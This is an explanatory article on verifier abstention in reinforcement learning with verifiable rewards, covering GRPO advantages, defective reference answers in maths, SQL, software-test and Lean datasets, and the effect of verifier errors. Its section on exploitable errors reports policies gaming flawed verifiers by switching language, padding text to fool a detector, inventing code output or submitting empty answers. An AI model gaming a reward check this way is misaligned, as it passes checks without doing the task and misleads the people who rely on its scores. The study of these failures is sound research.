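# When reward verifiers should abstain in reinforcement learning with missing or unusable reference answers

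## What does a verifier do in reinforcement learning, and when can it give no verdict?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, where a stored answer or a set of software tests can show whether an attempt succeeded. The model being trained is called the policy, and the program or model that checks a response and issues a verdict is called the verifier. The reference answer is the stored answer, proof or test suite that the verifier checks against.

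Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on human feedback. People compared responses, and a second model learned to predict their preferences and supplied the reward. RLVR replaces that second model with a programmatic check. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credit DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. Most open reasoning models are now trained with RLVR. The check takes little compute, and nobody has to label each response by hand. But RLVR requires a usable reference answer and a check that runs to the end. When either is missing, the verifier can guess or abstain, meaning it returns no verdict.

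### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt, such as "What is 1/4 + 1/12?", whose reference answer in the dataset is 1/3. The policy generates a group of responses, say eight, which differ because it samples words partly at random. The verifier extracts the final answer from each response, compares it with 1/3, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, then converts the eight rewards into advantages. An advantage expresses how much better than its group a response scored. For response i with reward rᵢ, it is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

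Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the verifier accepts three of the eight responses. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each accepted response gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484, about +1.29, and each rejected one gets −0.375/0.484, about −0.77. In general, if the verifier accepts a share p of the group, each accepted response gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each rejected one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). If only one of the eight is accepted, its advantage is about +2.65, about twice that of each accepted response when three are accepted.

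Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source training tool, describes a gradient update that raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation can give questions unequal weight according to their difficulty, and some trainers leave this step out. In *Honesty Is a Race*, for example, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) train with groups of eight and subtract only the mean.

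Because the score is relative, a single reward changes the advantage of every response in the group. Suppose one of the five rejected responses gave 4/12, which is correct, but the comparison routine crashed on it and the crash was recorded as a 0. Had the verifier accepted it, four of the eight responses would have passed, and the advantages would have been +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. The crash changed that response's advantage from +1 to −0.77. It also raised the advantage of the other three correct responses from +1 to +1.29 and reduced the penalty on the four wrong responses from −1 to −0.77.

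If all eight rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a correct verifier, since some problems are too easy or too hard for the policy.

### Three kinds of verifier

Answer checkers handle most mathematics. They extract the final answer, normalize it (removing stray spaces, for example), and test whether it equals the reference by string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. This works for short answers of a fixed type, which many questions don't have. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions had a single-term numerical answer that rules could verify, and only 45.4% of exam questions drawn from many subjects did.

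Execution-based checkers run the response instead of reading it. They test a program with unit tests, which are small trials with known correct outputs, and they pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. Their verdicts cover only what the tests or the formal statement cover. Lean can certify that a proof establishes a statement, but the statement may mistranslate the intended problem.

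Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response, usually against a reference answer. Su and colleagues instruct a model to output 1 if the response matches an expert-written reference and 0 if it does not. Two different judge models agreed closely on this task. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, exceeded 0.86 for mathematics and 0.88 for college-level questions in other subjects. Kappa measures consistency rather than accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake. Still, the close agreement suggests that matching a response to a good reference is manageable even when the answer is a paragraph.

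Any of these checks can fail to produce a result. An answer checker may be unable to parse a formula, a test environment may not start, and a judge model told to print 1 or 0 may print something else.

### Accept, reject and no verdict

Most training code has no way to record such an event. Binary rewards are the prevailing standard in RLVR, and whatever is not a 1 usually becomes a 0. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment*, part of a training library, catches any exception or timeout in its mathematics checker and sets the score to 0.0. The environment then labels the response "incorrect", the same label it gives a wrong answer. ByteDance's *Source code for verl.workers.reward_manager.naive*, from another library, offers an optional time limit on each scoring call and assigns 0.0 when a call exceeds it, even though the response has not been judged. According to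 a comment in the code, the limit is there because the program scores responses one after another, so one very slow comparison would hold up the whole training run.

The grader for grade-school mathematics in XTuner, a third library, also gives 0 when it extracts no answer. A wrong answer gets a separately configurable score, which defaults to 0 as well. Su and colleagues also define a graded reward based on the judge's confidence, but it too gives 0 when the judge's output is neither 1 nor 0.

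If the verifier cannot parse a reference answer, it may even reward the policy. Until April 2025, the mathematics reward in Open R1, an open project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, was 1 whenever parsing failed. *Fix accuracy reward for math* (lewtun, 2025) replaced the 1 with an empty value, which excludes the sample from training. The old rule had produced misleading reward curves, in which the starting model looked accurate only because the software could not parse the reference answers.

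A verifier can instead return one of three results: accept, reject or no verdict. Parts of this scheme are already in use. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* describes an accuracy reward that skips an example, by returning an empty value, if it cannot parse the reference. In *iCoder-27B*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent run most of the development of a coding model, and human experts fixed some rules in advance, including "pass/fail/unjudged". *LEGO-RL* (2026), on training coding agents, calls for reporting an incomplete software build as a setup failure, not as a reward of zero.

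A verifier often needs the third verdict in agent training, because each response is a long session in a sandbox, an isolated machine where the policy runs commands, and the sandbox itself can fail. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) audited a sample of early sessions and found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the policy. The team had first blamed the learning algorithm for stalled and crashing runs and had spent considerable effort tuning it. Timeouts alone spoiled 6–7% of sessions until the team fixed how the system stored its software images.

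A third verdict, abstention, would not have caught every failure found, because a verifier can abstain only when the software detects a problem. In another 6–7% of samples, faulty system settings led verifiers to return the wrong verdict.

Not every timeout calls for abstention. A program that loops forever has failed its tests, so it is correct to reject it at the time limit. But a comparison routine can hang on a correct formula, so its timeout is no evidence that the formula is wrong. ClawGym II (2026), which trains agents in remotely hosted sandboxes, makes a similar distinction. It cuts off long tasks at a time limit, but discards sessions with an explicit sandbox failure, such as a failed initialization, and leaves them out of the advantage calculation. Sometimes the response and the checker both contribute to a timeout, as in the slow comparisons that worried programmers at ByteDance,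 which arise when the policy produces a long, degenerate response. Telling these cases apart requires a record of why each check ended, which a reward of 0 alone doesn't provide.

### Soundness, completeness and coverage

A verifier that returns a verdict can err by accepting an incorrect response (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). What counts as correct depends on what the designer of the reward intended. The designer usually wants a correct final answer, but Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive when the verifier accepts it.

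Soundness is the property of accepting no incorrect response. Completeness is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and abstentions on correct responses count against it. Coverage is the share of cases on which the verifier gives any verdict. The last two are linked by an identity:

completeness = coverage on correct responses × acceptance rate among the correct responses judged

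Take an invented verifier and 200 responses, half of them correct.

| | Accept | Reject | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 81 | 9 | 10 | 100 |
| Incorrect responses | 4 | 76 | 20 | 100 |

Coverage is 170 out of 200, or 85%. Coverage of the correct responses is 90%, and the verifier accepts 81 of the 90 it covers, which is also 90%. Completeness is therefore 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The verifier is not sound, because it accepts four incorrect responses.

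If the pipeline records every abstention as a 0, the table loses a column and both error rates change. The verifier now appears to reject 19% of correct responses, although it rejected only 10% of those it judged. Its false-positive rate falls from 5% (4 of 80) to 4% (4 of 100) because the 20 incorrect responses it failed to judge now count as correct rejections. In the extreme case that Xin (2026) describes in *Where the Verifier Fails*, a verifier that crashes on every input would have a measured false-positive rate of zero.

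The identity also separates faults that need different repairs. One of the answer checkers that Xin tested on correct answers returned a verdict on 87.3% of them and accepted every one it judged, so its completeness was 0.873 × 1. The whole shortfall came from failed execution, so loosening the checker's standard of equality would not have helped on those answers. A checker with the same completeness but full coverage would instead have wrongly rejected 12.7% of the correct answers.

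Soundness by itself is easy to get. A verifier that never returns a verdict accepts no incorrect response, and its completeness is zero.

### Whose abstention, and over how many responses

A verifier abstaining is different from a policy learning to say "I don't know". *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gives the policy +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) mixes in questions that lack the information needed to answer them. On these questions, the policy earns 0.3 for admitting that it does not know, or 1.0 if it also identifies what is missing, on top of a reward of 1 for correct formatting. It loses a point for the same admission on an answerable question. In both schemes, the verifier still has to score each response,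 which requires a reference answer or a label marking the question as unanswerable. Rewarding "I don't know" does not provide that information when it is missing.

A verifier can abstain at two levels. In prompt-level abstention, it gives no verdict on any response to a prompt, typically because the reference answer is missing or wrong. An example is the empty value that Hugging Face returns for an unreadable reference. In response-level abstention, the verifier gives no verdict on some of the responses to a prompt, typically because it cannot parse them or compare them with the reference. The discarded sessions in ClawGym II are an example.

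The two cases affect GRPO differently when a pipeline gives them a numeric reward. If the reference is unreadable and all eight responses receive 0, or all eight receive 1 as in the old Open R1 code, every advantage is zero. The prompt wastes computation and distorts the reported average reward, but it does not push the policy. If the verifier fails on one correct response and the other seven get mixed verdicts, the correct response gets the advantage of −0.77 worked out above, which pushes the policy away from it.

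A developer can check for unparseable reference answers before training starts by trying to parse them all, and set aside the prompts that fail, but can detect an unparseable response only after the policy has written it. A wrong reference answer is harder to find than an unparseable one because it still parses, so a verifier will abstain on it only if something other than the parser gives a reason for doubt.

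## In what ways are reference answers missing or unusable, and how often?

Reference answers are missing or unusable in six main ways. The table gives an invented example of each and the responses a verifier would misjudge if it did not abstain.

| Defect | Example | Can a developer find it before training? | Responses misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | A proof problem with an empty answer field | Yes, by looking for the field | Potentially all, since there is nothing to compare them with |
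| Unreadable reference | A formula with a missing bracket | Yes, by trying to parse it | Potentially all |
| Wrong reference | 2 + 3 × 4, stored as 20 | Only by solving the problem again | Every correct response, and any that repeats the error |
| One of several right answers | "Name a prime between 20 and 30", stored as 23 | Often, by asking for every valid answer | Only those that answer 29 |
| Ambiguous or unsolvable question | A question about a diagram that the dataset omits | Missing diagrams, yes; ambiguity, sometimes | Potentially all |
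| Tests that don't match the task | A test that calls a function by a name the task never gave | Often, by comparing the task, the tests and some attempts | Correct programs that use another name |

The last defect also runs the other way: if the tests skip something the task asked for, the verifier accepts programs that lack it.

How a verifier should respond to a defect depends on the last column. If it has no readable reference, it cannot judge anything, so it should abstain on the whole prompt. It should do the same if the reference is known to be wrong. But in the prime-number example, the verifier correctly accepts 23 and rejects 25, and abstaining on the whole prompt would discard those verdicts. Many verdicts can also be correct when the tests are mismatched.

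### Mathematics

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that many problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad have no short answer, and that where one exists, guessing it is often much easier than deriving it. Other problems lose their answers when software extracts them from books and websites. An empty answer field is easy to spot, but extraction can also fill the field with text that isn't an answer. In *Big-Math*, a dataset built for reinforcement learning, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) found two competition problems whose stored "solution" was a sentence explaining that none was provided.

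Wrong answers are rare in some well-known datasets. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the answer key for 1,000 grade-school problems from the GSM8K test set with responses from OpenAI's o3 model and examined the disagreements. Eleven answers were wrong and nine questions were ambiguous. This method misses any error that the model shares with the key, so the combined 2% is a lower bound.

The errors can also be concentrated among problems that models find hard. In a training set derived from open-rs, a collection of mathematics problems, *RREDCoT* (2026) reports wrong reference answers for almost all the simple-looking questions that were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution. The wrong answers may be why models found these questions hard. If so, a developer who selects problems that a model usually fails will also select wrong references.

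Labels that mark a question as unanswerable may also be wrong. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) ran four models on 35,641 questions from AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline to answer when they should. All four contradicted the published label on 32.6% of the questions about moral choices, but on 0.9% of a set adapted from GSM8K. The models shared a training method and could share mistakes, so their joint disagreement is a reason to inspect a label but doesn't prove it wrong.

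### Database queries

Error rates are much higher in Text2SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. The verifier runs the policy's query and a reference query and compares the results. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) randomly sampled 600 items from the training set of BIRD, a widely used Text2SQL dataset, and corrected 372 of them (62%). One author proposed a correction for each item and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the check passed. Another author settled disagreements.

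Only two items led to a dispute, but this is weak evidence that the errors were clear-cut, because the second author was checking a proposed correction rather than writing a new query. Earlier studies also reported an error rate above 50% for BIRD. In a smaller BIRD test set, the company Arcwise corrected 161 of 498 items (32.3%), and two members of Zhu and Kang's team judged those corrections sound.

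### Software tests

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks drawn from the history of real software projects. A model must add a feature so that new, hidden tests pass and existing functions still work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for an older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

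The audit began with an automated filter that checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed. In the first, AI agents with access to each project's code ran the tests and studied how earlier attempts had failed, so that they could separate real gaps in the instructions from gaps a programmer could fill by reading nearby code. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgment that 200 tasks were broken, 27.4% of the benchmark.

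In the second review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They assessed the instructions, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Much of the difference between the engineers' and agents' results came from tests that cover too little. This was the most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark among the engineers, compared with 4.1% among the agents. The other defects were tests that enforce unstated implementation details, instructions that omit requirements the hidden tests enforce, and instructions that point to the wrong behavior.

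Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any defects in them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. Some tests, for example, required the exact class name the original programmer had used. This range is lower than OpenAI's figure at least partly because it counts only unsolvable tasks, whereas OpenAI also counted tests that are too easy to pass.

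Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model in OpenAI's account passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so if 27.4% of tasks are broken, it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. On the engineers' count of broken tasks, that figure is at least 14.4%. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that weak tests let through. In training, weak tests would reward such solutions, and overly strict tests would withhold reward from correct ones.

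### Formal proofs

The formal statement is a weak point for Lean proofs. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. They wrote programs to find known traps. In Lean, for instance, a number divided by zero is zero, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A translation into Lean that overlooks these rules can change a problem's meaning without causing an error. When a program found a risky expression, it tried to prove that the dangerous case could not arise, and flagged the expression if the proof failed.

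The audit produced 4,833 findings. Some are false alarms, one statement can trigger several findings, and the same problem recurs in different versions, so the total is not a count of defective problems. The 398 findings that come with a machine-checkable certificate, for example that the statement is unprovable or only trivially true, are more reliable. About half of these are a single kind of fault in ProverBench, a benchmark whose files declare 199 axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model could "prove" the result by citing it.

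Finding other faults requires understanding the mathematics. One translation keeps an inequality but drops the second half of the question, about when the two sides are equal. In another case the source itself is false. According to a ProverBench problem, the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The formula has x and u swapped.

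Language models can help find such mismatches, but they also raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend using models to screen problems and having people make the final decision.

How a faulty statement would affect RLVR depends on whether it is unprovable or too weak. An unprovable statement only wastes computation, since every attempt scores 0. After the team corrected 20 such statements, one prover solved three and another solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. A statement that is too weak is worse because a proof of the wrong thing earns a reward. An earlier version of one problem in the benchmark CombiBench had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows, so a trivial proof passed.

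### What curators remove

Developers of RLVR datasets usually delete problems they cannot check, which amounts to prompt-level abstention before training starts. In Big-Math, the best-documented case, Albalak and colleagues kept 204,112 of 643,374 problems. Their filters matched 40,509 proofs, 87,984 multi-part questions and 117,018 multiple-choice questions, with some overlap. They removed proofs because those written in ordinary language cannot be verified quickly, and multi-part questions because there is no settled way to score partial success. They removed multiple-choice questions, despite their usable answer keys, because a policy can guess the letter. They also removed problems with no extractable final answer and 625 that contained code for drawing a diagram.

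Other teams report similar cuts, though their totals mix uncheckable items with other kinds:

| Dataset | Before | After | Removed as uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond* | 53,682 | 34,515 | Non-integer answers, multiple choice, missing figures |
| *P1-VL* (2026), physics olympiads | 13,432 | 8,033 | Proofs, drawing tasks, missing figures, disputed answers |
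| *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) | about 20,000 | 4,325 | Proofs, answers with no stable format |

*Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes removing about 24% of a set of science and mathematics questions, including those whose formulas did not compile and those that a language model judged incomplete. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes removing open-ended prompts without a unique final answer, but gives no count.

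Some unusable items can be made usable by rewriting them. Albalak and colleagues had a language model rewrite multiple-choice questions as open ones, and after filtering they added 47,010 of these to Big-Math, bringing it to 251,122 problems. *RIMO* (2025), an olympiad benchmark, turns proofs into questions with integer answers. For example, a proof that several circles meet at a point can become a question about how many points they share. Such answers are easy to check, but a model can get them right without the proof.

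Curators also check the reference answers they keep. For contest problems with no official answer, *RIMO* requires at least two of three community sources to agree. The *P1-VL* team had three models extract the answer from each written solution and discarded the item unless two agreed, which catches extraction errors but not errors in the solution itself. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept a problem only if one of two strong models reproduced the stored answer. Albalak and colleagues applied a similar rule to much of their data, and acknowledge that it probably removes correct but very hard problems, which biases the dataset toward easier ones. Such a rule can also keep a wrong answer if the model makes the same mistake.

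Filtering by difficulty, by contrast, can keep problems with wrong answer keys. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* sampled each problem eight times with a strong model and kept those with fewer than six attempts marked correct. A problem with a wrong key will usually pass that filter, because the model's correct answers count as failures.

Extracted reference answers are sometimes bad enough that using them does harm. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes selecting worked solutions as training text, not computing rewards. Most of the problems had no reference answer. For those that did, rejecting solutions that disagreed with it made the trained model worse. The paper attributes many of the disagreements to faulty extraction, which included leaving out some of a problem's conditions.

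### Training on wrong references

When curation misses a wrong reference answer, the policy is rewarded for matching it. Zhu and Kang found correct answers among the "incorrect" ones used in a well-known experiment, which had suggested that such errors hardly matter. In that experiment, a model trained only on the "incorrect" answers came within 5% of the same model trained on correct ones. The "incorrect" answers were attempts by the model itself, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, and eight of the 20 that Zhu and Kang checked were correct.

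They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong answer with the list, and GPT-5 looked for matches that the checker had missed. People inspected 100 of GPT-5's judgments, revised its instructions, and found no errors in a fresh sample of 100, which puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. In all, 16.4% of the "incorrect" answers were actually correct and were removed. Answers mislabeled because of incomplete keys made up 9.0% of the original set, and failed comparisons explained most of the other removals. This left 12,769 problems with wrong references.

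The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these with GRPO, using groups of 16 responses. Accuracy was lower than with clean training data by 9.0 points on MATH-500, a standard test set, 10.0 points on AIME competition problems and 8.5 points on AMC problems. The model did about as well when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. In further runs that mixed right and wrong references, the average drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong ones, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

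The wrong references were answers that the policy already tended to give, which helps to explain the damage. A random wrong number rarely matches a response. If only two of eight responses repeat the stored error, the GRPO formula gives each of those two an advantage of +1.73 and every correct response −0.58. The policy earned 149% more reward on the wrong references than on clean ones because it was rewarded for mistakes it already made. Its responses also became 5–24% shorter, and it was less likely than before training to solve a problem when given several attempts. Random integers as references were even more harmful, and pushed accuracy below that of the untrained model.

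Zhu and Kang next tried five modified training algorithms on data with 50% wrong references. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1–7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. One of them, PGFC, corrects rewards for a known error rate, but it failed even when given the true rate. The correction assumes that errors are random, but here they depend on the question. The error rate also doesn't identify which references are wrong. Another method discards groups in which every response gets the same reward, but it keeps the harmful groups, which have mixed rewards.

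The missing information has to come from checking the references, and Gupta and Joshi read the study as showing that re-verifying labels was the only remedy that worked. The direct evidence for this is from Text2SQL, where Zhu and Kang trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the 600 original BIRD items and on the corrected versions. Training on the corrected data gave accuracy 5.7–12.1 points higher, and PGFC again failed to close the gap. For mathematics, they compared clean with wrong references but did not repair the wrong ones and retrain.

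Checking every reference by hand is expensive, so some developers use the policy to help. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes training software that compares a stored answer with one the policy gives consistently, and can replace the stored answer between rounds of training. This might fix a random clerical error, but it is unlikely to fix the references in Zhu and Kang's experiment, because the policy may favor the same wrong answer as the key.

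## What happens to training when the verifier guesses?

A verifier that cannot judge a response but must return a verdict has to guess. It can accept every such response, choose at random, or reject every one, as most training code does. The harm depends largely on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts each incorrect response with probability a and rejects each correct one with probability b, whatever else the response contains. Let c be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The average reward is a for an incorrect response and 1 − b for a correct one, so one formula covers both:

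average reward = a + (1 − a − b) × c

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant a. The remaining signal is proportional to J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier.

GRPO then divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, correct responses therefore have an average advantage J/σ higher than incorrect ones. The table gives this gap for a prompt that the policy answers correctly three times in eight.

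| a (false positives) | b (false negatives) | J | Share accepted | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 37.5% | +2.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 36.3% | +1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 56.3% | −0.20 |

When J is positive, the update still favors correct responses, but less strongly. When J is zero, the verdicts carry no information about correctness. When J is negative, the policy learns to prefer wrong answers. Dividing by σ does not restore the lost signal, because random errors add their own variation and σ hardly changes.

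Suppose a verifier guesses on a random share u of responses and is always right on the rest. If it rejects all the responses in that share, a is 0 and b is u. If it accepts them all, a is u and b is 0, and if it tosses a coin for each, both are u/2. J is 1 − u in all three cases, so by this measure it doesn't matter how the verifier guesses.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where many such updates lead. They treat each prompt as a choice among a few recurring approaches, some correct and some not, and follow the total probability p of choosing an incorrect one. In the simplest version of their model, p changes at the rate

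dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. As long as J is positive, the model predicts that random errors slow training but leave the final accuracy unchanged, which the paper calls "rate, not fate". A J of 0.5 would roughly double the number of steps. The prediction applies only to problems that the policy sometimes solves, since p cannot move from exactly 1.

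To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs for each setting.

| J | a | b | Solved on first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
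| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted it would. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

The two settings with a J of 0.3 match a verifier that cannot judge 70% of responses and either rejects or accepts all of those. Rejecting them worked better by 1.4 points, which the J/σ formula may explain. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the verifier that rejects by default gives few rewards, so σ is about 0.19 and J/σ is 1.56. The one that accepts by default has a σ of about 0.44 and a J/σ of 0.68. The difference is smaller with groups of eight, and it reverses once the policy solves more than half of its attempts. In this model, then, false positives do more harm than false negatives on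 problems the policy usually fails, and less harm on problems it usually solves.

### Does more training make up for random errors?

Rad and colleagues ran their experiment without the KL penalty, which is common in RLVR and penalizes the policy for moving too far from the starting model. With the penalty, training settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull back toward the starting model. Random errors weaken the push, so the policy settles closer to the starting model. *Rate or Fate?* includes this case in its theory, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a fixed penalty, random errors make the final accuracy strictly lower than it would be with correct rewards.

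The loss varies widely between models. When El Mansouri and colleagues set a to 0.3 and b to 0.4, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. Part of the loss may come from the training setup. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs omitted clipping, which limits how much an update can change the policy, and that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

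*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with random verifier errors. Adding computation by sampling more responses per prompt did not close the gap with training on correct verdicts. Low error rates can still do little harm. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on similar problems and flipped 10% of verdicts. Two runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that correct verdicts gave. On a different set of problems, with 30% flipped, the figures were 61% and 83%.

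Hou also tried a verifier that checked only whether the answer had the required format. The policy learned to use the format 97% of the time, so its reward was nearly perfect, but it kept only 30% and 16% of the improvement in accuracy. The verifier's errors were systematic because it accepted every wrong answer in the right format.

### Errors that the policy can exploit

When a verifier's errors are systematic, they depend on some property of the response, such as its wording, which the policy can learn to produce or avoid. Random errors give the policy no such pattern to learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on problems with known answers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B learned to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct verifier, their accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

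Random errors mostly delayed learning, whether the verifier accepted 20% of incorrect responses or rejected 50% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo3-7B was an exception and finished with lower performance when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

Systematic false negatives also caused delays, because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response written in English, so it initially rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

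Recording every failed check as a 0 does less harm when the policy can avoid the failures. If a checker cannot parse some formats, for example, the policy can learn to use others. It still loses some learning before it switches. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Xu and colleagues in which repairing a rule-based checker's false negatives raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. The policy cannot work around a verifier that rejects every answer in a subject, so it learns nothing in that subject.

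Systematic false positives did more damage. In one setting, the verifier accepted any answer within a set margin of the correct one. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every incorrect response. Nearly all the rewards in each group were then 1, so the advantages were zero and accuracy stopped improving well below the level reached with a correct verifier.

In other runs, the verifier accepted any response containing a chosen word. At the start of training, an ordinary response earned a reward about 20% of the time, while one with the word always did, so GRPO reinforced responses containing it. The models adopted a whole style of writing that went with the word, rather than just inserting it into their usual answers. One word led to a polite opening followed by mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. Another led the model to write code and then invent its output. That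 run ended with a pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first attempt, of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage. They score the responses with a correct verifier, compute each one's advantage, and average it over the responses that contain a given pattern. If four of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A pattern's conditional advantage is then +1 if it appears only in correct responses and −1 if it appears only in wrong ones.

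When a pattern was already common before training, giving it a positive score tended to cause a plateau, and giving it a negative score tended to cause a collapse. Rare patterns with a positive score could still spread because the policy learned them along with correct behavior. Those with a negative score tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

The average error rate before training can therefore mislead a developer. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted margin, so that the verifier accepted only answers slightly too high or only answers slightly too low, its initial false-positive rate fell. Yet the policy ended up less accurate than with the full margin, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the one-sided errors pushed its answers consistently in one direction. J has the same weakness because it measures the verifier's errors on the policy's current responses.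 It can start well above zero and fall as the policy learns to produce responses that the verifier wrongly accepts.

When training switched to a correct verifier on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a correct verifier on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

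These were simple sums with errors the researchers planted, but similar failures occur with real verifiers. Judge models can accept empty responses or ones containing only generic phrases. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed with a judge that answered only yes or no, mostly because the policy learned to submit nothing. The policies settled into this behavior within about 170 steps.

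A false positive is harmful in this way only if the policy finds it and can repeat it. For example, in a study by Zhang cited by Gupta and Joshi, weak unit tests inflated the training reward but did not lower accuracy on a stricter set of tests. Such cases make it hard to predict how much harm a guess will do.

### The case for tolerating guesses

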